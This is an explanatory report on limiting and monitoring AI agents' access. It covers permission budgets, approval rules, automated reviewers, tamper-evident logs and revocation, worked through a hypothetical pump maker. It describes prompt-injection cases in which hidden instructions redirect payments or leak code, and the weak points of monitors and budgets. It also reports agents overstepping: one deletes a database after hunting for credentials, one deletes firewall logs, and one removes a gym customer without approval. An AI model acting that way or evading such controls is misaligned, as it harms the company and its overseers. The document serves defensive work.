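| Original task | Buy 50 castings from an approved supplier |
| Exact request | Create a supplier record with a bank account ending in 4471 |
| Combined effect | The company could pay an account whose number came from an email that arrived today |
| Evidence | Links to the email and to the supplier's entry in the business register |
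| Can the company undo it? | Yes, until the first payment |

The last row follows *Let the Agent Do It?*, which recommends that prompts show whether the user can recover from an action. The issuer should fill in the screen from its own records because, as Parkinson and colleagues warn, an injected instruction may control what the agent says it is doing. The clerk's approval covers only this request, so a different account number needs a new approval.

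### Approval by rule or by a model

A rule saves time only if it decides a request without further review. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the task, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. People who reviewed each action separately blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions. Another group set a rule in advance for each of four kinds of action ("allow", "ask" or "never") and blocked only about 40%.

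The rule-writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them. They approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group without rules. The reason isn't clear, and the comparison is imperfect because each rule-writer saw a different selection of actions. Still, the pump maker should write rules that approve or refuse a request outright, such as approving "one extra part from this pump's parts list, costing up to €300", instead of rules like "ask about unusual parts".

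A model can also review requests. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the commands that the company had planted for the testers. In an earlier evaluation, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases of an agent overstepping. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but read too much into an instruction from the user, such as "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed code change).

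The reviewer blocks an agent from searching for other credentials after a login error, for example, which is how the PocketOS deletion began. Anthropic says the reviewer doesn't replace careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure. The pump maker could use such a reviewer to check the maintenance agent's requests for parts, but not to approve suppliers.

### Elastic least privilege

A company can limit how much extra access an agent gets in total, instead of deciding each request separately. Parkinson and colleagues (October 2026) propose a detailed scheme for this called elastic least privilege. It has no experimental results yet. The figures in their worked example come from a short simulation, with settings chosen to make the scheme's behaviour visible.

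| Part | Meaning | Maintenance agent (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | What the agent holds between tasks, at no cost | Read sensors and repair history |
| Envelope | The most it can get without its owner changing the policy | Also read manuals and stock, reserve parts and write work orders |
| Ceiling | Operations and combinations that no budget can buy | Any command to a machine's controller |
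| Lease | The time limit on each extra permission | 60 minutes to read, 20 to write |
| Budget | Units that pay for extra permissions and refill over time | 600 units, refilling at 5 a minute |
| Visible cost | The price of each option, shown to the planner | "Read this manual: 1.5 units a minute" |

The planner is the part of the agent that chooses its actions, usually the language model. It receives a count of the units each option would use and the units its unused permissions are consuming. It can return a permission early to save units. If the issuer refuses a request, the planner receives the reason and any alternative that would use fewer units.

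The agent pays for as long as it holds a permission, whether or not it uses it:

cost per minute = s × Σ hw

The sum runs over the agent's extra permissions. The weight w is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, which means changing settings or other people's access. A lease can last up to 60/w minutes, so an administrative permission ends in under seven minutes. The factor h starts at 1 and rises with each recent request, including refused ones, so a burst of requests quickly increases the formula's value.

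The factor s, which Parkinson and colleagues call stiffness, rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination:

s = 1/(1 − φ)

Here φ is the share of the combination that the session already has. If the combination has three parts, holding one gives s = 1.5 and holding two gives s = 3. Holding all three would make the formula divide by zero, but the issuer checks the ceiling before it applies the formula and refuses the request.

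When the budget reaches zero, the issuer withdraws every extra permission. If a request is within the envelope but needs more than the remaining budget, the issuer passes it to the owner, who can increase the budget for that request alone.

In the worked example, a coding agent repairs a failing build. It starts with read access to the code, asks for write access six minutes later, and returns both permissions when it finishes. This uses 93 units of its budget, whereas taking both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240. In a second task, a hidden instruction tells the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent gets read access to eight private repositories before the next one would exceed its budget. The owner then sees one request covering 22 repositories instead of 22 prompts. The ceiling, not the budget, stops the agent from publishing the code.

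The budget limits total access over time. In any hour, an agent that starts with a full budget can use at most 600 + 5 × 60 = 900 units, enough for at most 300 minutes of write access to one resource. This limit holds even if an attacker controls the planner, but only if the agent has no other route to the same systems. Using a forgotten token like the one at PocketOS would not draw on the budget.

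Parkinson and colleagues point out that this limits exposure rather than harm, since a leak can take seconds. An attacker could also use a malicious quotation to exhaust the budget deliberately, which might stop the pump maker's orders for the day. A generous refill rate can also bring back standing access. With the example's settings, one read permission uses about 1.6 units a minute if the agent has also read untrusted text and renews the lease every hour. The budget refills at 5 units a minute, so the agent could renew the lease forever. The issuer should therefore end every lease when its task ends.

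If an agent keeps needing the same extra permission, the scheme suggests that the owner consider adding it to the baseline. If a third of the pump maker's bearing jobs needed a shaft, for example, the head of maintenance could add shafts to the task sheet. This is safer than adding them to the baseline because the permission still ends with the job.

### The rule of two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that, until there is a reliable way to detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these in one session: untrusted input, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the ability to change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should have human approval or another reliable check. Meta based the rule partly on Willison's lethal trifecta, but the rule also covers attacks that change data without sending any out.

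Suppose the pump maker again wants its reorder agent to handle complaints about late payments. The agent's task sheets exclude bank details and payments, but somebody puts both back within its envelope. A supplier then writes that an invoice is overdue. The table shows the price at each step, ignoring the surcharge for repeated requests.

| Step (illustrative) | What the session now has | s | Cost per minute |
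|---|---|---|---|
| Read the supplier's mail | Untrusted input | 1.5 | 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 |
| Also read the supplier's bank details | Untrusted input and sensitive data | 3 | (1 + 1) × 3 = 6 |
| Release the payment | All three | None | Refused |

Reading the bank details quadruples the cost, because it also raises the cost of the mail access. The agent can't get around the refusal by giving up its mail access first, because the issuer records every permission the session has held. It does this because a hidden instruction stays in the conversation after mail access ends. Noyan's forbidden combinations would also work better with such a record.

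Meta's rule is a little more flexible. It lets an agent browse the web and then switch to sensitive data in the same session if the agent permanently loses its ability to communicate. The elastic scheme would not allow the switch, because the session has already had that ability. Meta's rule allows more legitimate work, but the company has to be sure that nothing can turn communication back on.

An agent can still cause harm with only two of the three. If the reorder agent reads a quotation and places an order at an inflated price, it has used untrusted input and changed something, but may not have touched sensitive data. The pump maker therefore keeps the stricter bans on pairs of actions in its task sheets, including the ban on both reading a supplier's message and requesting a purchase.

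### Splitting the work between two sessions

The company can still automate most of the work on the complaint by splitting it between two sessions. One reads the supplier's mail and identifies the invoice, but can't access bank details or prepare a payment. The other starts with a fresh conversation and doesn't receive the supplier's text. It looks up the invoice and the bank details in the ERP system and prepares the payment for the head of finance. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners call such roles "Reader" and "Actuator", and recommend strict controls on what passes between agents.

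The split fails if the wrong data crosses it.

| What the first session passes on (illustrative) | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|
| The supplier's email | Give instructions to the session that prepares payments |
| A summary written by the model | The same, if the summary repeats the hidden instruction |
| A form with the invoice and account numbers | Supply their own account number |
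| An invoice number that software finds in the ERP system | Get a genuine invoice paid early |

Only the invoice number is safe enough. If the company pays whichever account is on the form, an attacker doesn't need to persuade the model, so the form isn't safe just because it contains no sentences.

Surapani and colleagues explain this by distinguishing who has authority from where information came from. Splitting the session divides the authority, but information can still flow between the halves, including through a shared notes file. Parkinson and colleagues add that a new session doesn't help if it picks up the same three properties. In their scheme, the agent can't open a new session just to clear its record, because the issuer creates one only when the owner starts a task.

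A system can also track where data came from. If the second session opens a file based on supplier mail, the issuer would count that session as having untrusted input too. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks files this way. It caught 69 of 80 test violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 48 with the tracking turned off. With incomplete logs it caught 51, so the pump maker shouldn't rely on tracking alone.

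### Risk budgets for people

Researchers designed risk budgets for people long before they considered agents. In 2004, JASON, a scientific group that advises the US government, proposed them for the intelligence community. According to Parkinson and colleagues, one token would represent the risk of letting an average person with Secret clearance view one document on a screen for a day. Riskier access would require more tokens. Designs from 2007 and 2008 added a zone of priced access between "allow" and "deny", and a market where employees could buy tokens. A 2010 scheme punished people who used up their budgets.

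The closest precedent is budget-aware role-based access control, from 2012 and 2013. Users paid for permissions from a budget that expired each round. Weaker roles cost less, extra permissions cost more, and combinations that separation of duties forbade had an infinite price.

Its designers worried that people would find constant pricing decisions a burden and would spend leftover budget before it expired. An agent's planner can compare prices at every step, and a budget that refills continuously has no spending deadline. But the old schemes also relied on self-interest, since people who overspent were more likely to face an audit. The threat of an audit doesn't deter a language model, so it might ignore the prices.

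### Whether a planner economises when it sees the cost

Parkinson and colleagues reran the benchmark of over-privileged choices with privilege labels and an instruction to prefer the least privilege, and the two measures worked well together. Each label included a cost, such as "write, cost 3/10", which the models could ignore. The researchers also tested the measures separately, and the results for Qwen3.5-397B show what each contributed.

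| What the model received | Used a higher-privilege tool too early | Used one at any point | Finished without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Cost labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| An instruction to prefer least privilege | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The labels alone halved the early use of powerful tools, but mostly delayed their use rather than preventing it. In one scenario, the model had to publish an article. Without labels, it tried one ordinary tool, got a temporary error and switched to a powerful one. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools once and then used the same powerful one. With both the labels and the instruction, it retried the first ordinary tool, which worked.

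The models responded to the content of the cost labels, because similar labels about response times didn't reduce the early use of powerful tools in any model. A planner therefore takes some account of cost, but it economises much more when also told to. The test had no budget that could run out and no charge for holding unused permissions, so the full elastic scheme remains untested.

*Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested two small OpenAI models on 765 tasks, each with a budget of 50 units and tools that cost 5 to 50 units per call. When GPT-4.1 mini could see the prices and its spending, its average cost fell from 102.1 units to 43.4, but it still went over budget in 32.8% of tasks. GPT-5 nano went over in about 12%. Only the methods that blocked overspending kept every task within budget.

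More encouragingly, *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) found that agents that could see their remaining budget changed their strategy and got better results with fewer resources. However, *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak correlation (about 0.35) between how strong an agent was and how well it judged its budget, although it tested just five agents.

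The pump maker can add cost labels to its tool descriptions and one instruction to the prompt. It has to write the labels itself, because a tool supplier could label a dangerous tool as low-cost. The issuer has to enforce the budget, since even the models that used less of it sometimes used too much.

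## Testing, monitoring and revoking an agent's access

The pump maker now has task sheets, a credential issuer and spending caps, but ordinary work rarely tests their limits. If the ERP system failed to check the quantity in a token, every genuine order for 200 bearings would still go through, and nobody would notice the fault. So the company has to test its controls by attempting actions they should block. The figures are illustrative.

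### Acceptance tests before launch

A tester takes tokens for the bearing order (200 bearings from supplier 212) and sends calls directly to a test copy of the ERP system, bypassing the language model. If the test included the model and it did not produce a bad order, the tester would not see that the ERP system would have accepted one. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, whereas an ordinary access check will not.

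| Attempt, with a new token each time (illustrative) | Correct result | Limit under test |
|---|---|---|
| Order 200 bearings from supplier 212 | Accepted | None, but it shows that the token works |
| Order 201 bearings | Refused | Quantity |
| Order from supplier 213 | Refused | Supplier |
| Change supplier 212's bank details | Refused | Operation |
| Place the valid order twice with one token | Second order refused | Single use |
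| Place the valid order after the token expires | Refused | Time |
| Sign the call with a different key | Refused | Holder |
| Send the token to the payment system | Refused | Receiving system |
| Place two €1,200 orders at once with €2,000 left under the daily cap | One refused | Running total |

The test includes a valid order because a broken system, or a token with a typo, would refuse everything and appear to pass. Most of the other attempts differ from the valid order in a single detail. If the tester sent an expired order for 9,000 motors, the ERP system might refuse it only because it had expired, and the tester would learn nothing about the quantity limit. The tester also checks the database after each refusal, since software sometimes makes a change and then returns an error.

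One test is usually enough to check a limit enforced by a fixed rule. A classifier, or a model that reviews requests, needs many more tests because it can treat two similar requests differently. Even if it blocks all 60 planted attacks in a test, its true miss rate could be as high as 5%.

The tester then runs the whole agent on quotations that contain hidden instructions. Many existing tests mainly count how often the model obeys. Surapani and colleagues argue that such tests should measure how much authority an instruction can use once the agent obeys it, and should distinguish data leaks from irreversible actions. The pump maker also leaves a fake administrator's password in a file on the agent's server, much like the real one that PocketOS's agent found, and sets an alert for anyone who tries it.

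The company repeats the tests whenever the model, the ERP system or a tool changes. Surapani and colleagues point out that a tool's supplier can expand an agent's capabilities without the company installing any new code.

### Log-only mode

Acceptance tests can't show whether the limits suit the work, so the pump maker runs its task sheets in log-only mode for 30 days before enforcing them. In this mode, the system checks every call against the new rules and logs those it would have refused, while the agent keeps its existing permissions.

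Suppose the rules would have stopped 70 of the month's 1,200 orders. The head of purchasing reviews them and finds that 45 were for parts whose suppliers had changed the part number. Those orders were legitimate, so the task sheet has to allow them. In another 20, the agent had opened records it didn't need, which the rules are meant to prevent. The head of purchasing has to make some phone calls to explain the last five.

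The agent keeps its broad access during the log-only period, so the limits being tested don't yet protect anything. Before the period starts, the company should remove permissions that no task needs. It should also enforce the bans on payments and bank details from the first day, and use log-only mode only for limits that might disrupt ordinary work. The period needs an end date, or the agent will keep its broad access indefinitely.

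The record also doesn't show what the agent would have tried next if the rules had refused a call, and a month of logs will miss most rare jobs. The pump maker therefore enforces the rules on four orders a day for a week, and then on all 40. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend this kind of phased deployment, with continuous evaluation to decide when to expand an agent's access and when to cut it back. If one limit turns out to be wrong, the company returns that limit to log-only mode and leaves the old account switched off.

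### When a stricter setting leads to broader access

An issuer that granted nothing would get a perfect score for exposure, so the pump maker reports seven measures together. Suppose it compares two settings. The moderate one issues three-minute tokens for any part the supplier normally sells. The strict one issues one-minute tokens, and only for parts the company has ordered in the past 90 days.

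| Measure over 30 days and 1,200 orders (illustrative) | Moderate | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Over-grants: tasks with a permission they didn't need | 60 (5%) | 12 (1%) |
| Under-grants: tasks without a permission they needed | 24 (2%) | 240 (20%) |
| Planted attacks stopped | 47 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| Legitimate orders blocked | 12 (1%) | 180 (15%) |
| Delay for the slowest 5% of orders | 3 seconds or more | 5 hours or more |
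| Approval requests | 0.8 a day | 8 a day |
| Longest time to revoke a token | 3 minutes | 1 minute |

The number of blocked orders is lower than the number that lack a permission because a person approves some of the requests in time. The delay row covers the slowest orders because the median delay would be a few seconds under both settings.

A security team that looked only at over-grants, attacks and time to revoke would choose the strict setting. It also cuts the month's exposure from 3,600 supplier-minutes to 1,200. (The difference of two attacks could easily be chance.)

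But the strict setting blocks six legitimate orders a day. At 20 minutes each, buyers spend two hours a day placing them by hand. On the tenth day the factory almost runs out of seals, and the head of purchasing asks IT to switch the agent's old account back on until somebody fixes the rules. It stays on for the other 20 days of the month:

864,000 supplier-minutes a day × 20 days = 17,280,000 supplier-minutes

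This is 4,800 times the moderate setting's total for the month. The strict setting was supposed to save 2,400 supplier-minutes, but an account that can write to 600 suppliers uses up that saving in four minutes.

An under-grant rate of 20% is realistic, since Noyan's recommended classifier had a slightly higher one. Surapani and colleagues also want tests of defences to count the legitimate tasks that a system refuses because they resemble attacks. The pump maker decides in advance to loosen any setting that blocks more than 2% of legitimate orders. It also sets an alert for when anyone reactivates an old account, because none of the seven measures would show this.

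### What the log has to record

After an incident, the company needs to know who authorised an action and under which permission. The pump maker uses the log entry that Microsoft recommends and adds versions, approvals, the material the agent had read, and the values before and after each change.

| Field | Entry for the bearing order (illustrative) | Why the company needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Buyer 17, task 8841 | Shows who wanted the order; for automatic orders, the stock rule and its owner |
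| Agent | Reorder agent, software version 14 | Identifies the program, model and prompt in use that day |
| Delegation | None | Names any sub-agent and the agent that started it |
| Permission | Purchase-order sheet, version 6; token 8841-1 | Shows what the rules allowed at the time, even if they have changed since |
| Approval | None needed | Otherwise names the approver and keeps the exact request they saw |
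| Action | Create order: supplier 212, 200 bearings | Records the values as well as the tool's name |
| Decision | ERP system accepted it at 10:03:20 | For a refusal, gives the rule that caused it |
| Sources read | Stock record; supplier 212's price | Shows what could have influenced the agent |
| Before and after | No order; order 55120 | Tells staff what to restore |

Many companies can't fill in the first row. A 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, which Surapani and colleagues cite, found that only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. Surapani and colleagues consider a call with a valid credential but no traceable sponsor more dangerous than one with no credential, because it passes every formal check.

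The agent must not be able to edit this record. In a hypothetical example from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, a malicious insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent's permissions allow both, so it deletes the logs. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs, and holding any request to delete them until a person reviews it. At the pump maker, the issuer and the ERP system write their own entries, so the agent doesn't need write access.

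The company can also make later changes detectable by giving each entry a fingerprint that depends on the one before:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

The hash function H turns any text into a short fingerprint. If somebody alters an old entry, its fingerprint changes, and so does every later one. An intruder who controls the log server could recalculate them all, so the company copies the latest fingerprint to a separate system every hour. This reveals tampering, but it can't show that an entry was true when the system wrote it. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues asked the public, among other questions, how to make agents' logs tamper-proof and verifiable.

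### Why misuse can look normal in a log

Suppose a hidden instruction makes the reorder agent buy 200 bearings that the factory doesn't need. The order comes from the real agent, with a valid token, and goes to an approved supplier at the correct price. Its identity and permission fields all match those of a genuine order, because the misuse lies in the reason for the order. The agencies' procurement scenario has the same problem, since an attacker's payments appear under a trusted agent's name.

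Software that looks for unusual behaviour can miss attacks and raise false alarms. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners note that companies usually tune such software to recognise normal behaviour, so it may not detect an attacker whose actions look normal. If the software flags 1% of ordinary orders and 90% of manipulated ones, and one of the month's 1,200 orders is manipulated, it will raise about 12 false alarms and an average of 0.9 real ones. Only about 7% of its alerts will be real, and staff may well stop reading them.

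Comparing the log with records that the agent can't influence is more useful. The agencies recommend several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports against system logs. Every night the pump maker matches each order to a buyer's request or a real stock shortage. An order caused by hidden text will have no such match. Investigators can then use the "sources read" field to find which documents to examine and which other tasks used them.

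This check fails if the attacker has also changed the stock record, so each week warehouse staff count the stock of the items in ten randomly chosen orders from the agent.

### Revoking access in order

Suppose a buyer notices at 10:03 that the reorder agent is placing orders nobody asked for. The company revokes its access in this order:

1. The issuer stops giving the agent new credentials. If the company cancelled the existing tokens first, the agent's application would just request replacements.
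2. The issuer tells the receiving systems to reject the agent's unexpired tokens, and administrators disable any passwords or keys it still has. This also stops a thief who has copied one.
3. IT halts the agent, its sub-agents and any workflows it has created.
4. Staff undo what they can, using their own accounts.

One switch should trigger the first three steps, and it has to work without the agent's cooperation. Some revocations also have to be automatic, because an agent can do damage faster than a person can respond, as when PocketOS's database was deleted in nine seconds. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend rules that restrict an agent's permissions as soon as it does something unexpected.

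Agents can create sub-agents without the operator seeing it, so sub-agents are easy to miss. The pump maker's issuer puts the task number on every token, including those for sub-agents, so it can cancel every token for task 8841. The agencies also recommend regularly comparing a register of approved agents with the agents that are running, and denying access to any agent or key that isn't on the register.

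The company suspends the agent's identity rather than deleting it. Surapani and colleagues propose four states for an agent: registered, active, suspended and retired. A suspended or retired agent has no access, but its record remains, so investigators can still tell which agent took the logged actions.

#### Tokens that outlast the order to stop

The ERP system can check a signed token without contacting the issuer, so it won't detect that the issuer revoked access at 10:03. An unused order token will work until it expires at 10:05, and the maintenance agent's four-hour read token could keep working for almost four hours.

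The receiving system can shorten this delay by fetching a list of cancelled token numbers. If the sensor database fetches the list every minute, the delay falls from four hours to one minute. The list stays short because the issuer can drop each number once its token expires. The company could also replace the issuer's signing key, which would cancel every agent's tokens at once. That is too disruptive for one faulty agent but right if somebody has broken into the issuer.

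An agent may still have access after the company cancels its token. Some systems check a token when a connection starts and then accept calls until the connection closes, so the company has to close the agent's connections too.

The pump maker practises this every quarter with a test agent that has one sub-agent. The company measures how long each system keeps accepting calls after the order to stop. The first drill might show that the ERP system stops within 30 seconds but the sensor database takes four hours, because nobody had connected it to the list.

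Revocation across companies is harder. One open problem that Surapani and colleagues list is how quickly partners learn that an agent's credentials are no longer valid. Booth and colleagues are considering SCIM, a standard for automatically creating, updating and removing identities across systems. SCIM could remove an agent's accounts from several systems, but it doesn't authorize individual calls.

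#### Undoing the damage

The pump maker's staff undo the agent's actions starting with the latest, since later actions may depend on earlier ones. They can cancel any order that the ERP system is still holding, but they have to phone the supplier if the order has gone out. They can restore a price in the shop, but customers who bought at the wrong price may be entitled to that price. They can't undo the disclosure of customer data to someone who has already seen it.

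An AI agent can make changes that it can't reverse. In August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had booked classes at an Australian gym further ahead than the gym allowed. It had also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval. The agent couldn't put the customer back, according to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026). With a log of the list from before the change, the gym's staff would at least know what to restore.

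### Official advice and its status

Three official or international efforts cover agents' access. All are voluntary, and they are at different stages.

| Effort | Status in early December 2026 | Position on access |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners | Published on 1 May 2026 | Low-risk, non-sensitive tasks only, with the fewest permissions possible |
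| NIST's project on agent identity | Still collecting comments; practice guide planned | Separate identities and short-lived, narrow credentials |
| Scientific meeting hosted by Singapore | Joint report published in July 2026 | Permissions for the current task, adjusted as the task changes |

The guidance from the Australian agency and its partners is the most complete of the three, and it may matter more than its voluntary status suggests. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, advises organisations to expect growing compliance demands and to build records showing how they reduced the risks. Results from acceptance tests and revocation drills would be good records to keep.

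NIST's project is moving more slowly. Booth and colleagues published their concept paper on 5 February and took comments until 2 April. Galluzzo (2026) reports more than 600 formal responses and still calls the project "planned" in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the announcement of a talk scheduled for 10 November. The NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project, has released a summary of the comments and now accepts feedback on a rolling basis, according to the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which the page uses where the concept paper wrote "AI".)

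The eventual practice guide is supposed to include working examples that the centre has built with commercial products. It won't initially cover outside agents from untrusted sources, so it wouldn't help the pump maker when a supplier's agent tries to negotiate with the pump maker's agent.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August post by staff members Fisher and Galluzzo, draws on the comments to describe what companies are getting wrong. For example, people share their own passwords with agents or give them long-lived keys. The post argues that companies can use existing standards to issue short-lived, narrowly scoped credentials. It also warns that an agent with strictly limited permissions may still find a forgotten credential or exploit a weakness in the software around it.

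More than 100 people from 13 countries, including staff of leading AI developers and government institutes, contributed to the report of the May 2026 Singapore meeting. They advise developers to attach permissions to the current task and not to the agent's lasting identity. The company that uses the agent should decide when the agent needs fresh authorisation. The contributors describe their findings on agents as exploratory and leave the retirement of agents, including how to revoke credentials and shut down sub-agents, to future work.

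### Whether agents should do consequential work

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend limiting agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks because they don't think anyone can yet verify that an agent is safe for other work. Standards and security tools for agents are immature. Existing evaluations can give different results after small changes in wording, and they only partly reproduce real working conditions. Failures can also come from interactions between components, which testing each component separately would miss. Until standards, tools and evaluations improve, the agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

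Many companies that build or use agents think it is acceptable to give agents more demanding work when good controls are in place. Security is their strongest example, because attackers work fast and a slow defence is also risky. In the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, two industry coalitions say agents are especially useful in cybersecurity because threats are growing and agents work quickly and at scale. Contributors to the Singapore report favour increasing an agent's autonomy in steps as it proves reliable.

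Governments are only partly on the cautious side. Booth and colleagues suggest that NIST's project could cover agents that take security actions and agents that help deploy software, though they acknowledge that security data makes the first kind riskier. Two other US agencies helped write the low-risk limit. The same guidance also recommends temporary credentials and human approval for high-impact actions, which would be unnecessary if agents did only low-risk work.

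A task's risk rating can depend on whether a company assesses it before or after adding controls. Buying parts for a factory may be consequential, but with the ERP system's caps, approved suppliers and 30-minute hold, a single mistake is affordable and often reversible. The agencies' method of classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility could support rating such purchases low-risk. But a company could use the same reasoning to approve almost anything by pointing to controls that exist only on paper.

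The pump maker therefore counts a control only if it has passed its acceptance test and works regardless of what the model does. On that basis, the reorder agent may place capped orders and the maintenance agent may open work orders. People still handle supplier records and payments. If an update to the ERP system breaks the quantity check, ordering goes back to the buyers until the check passes its test again.
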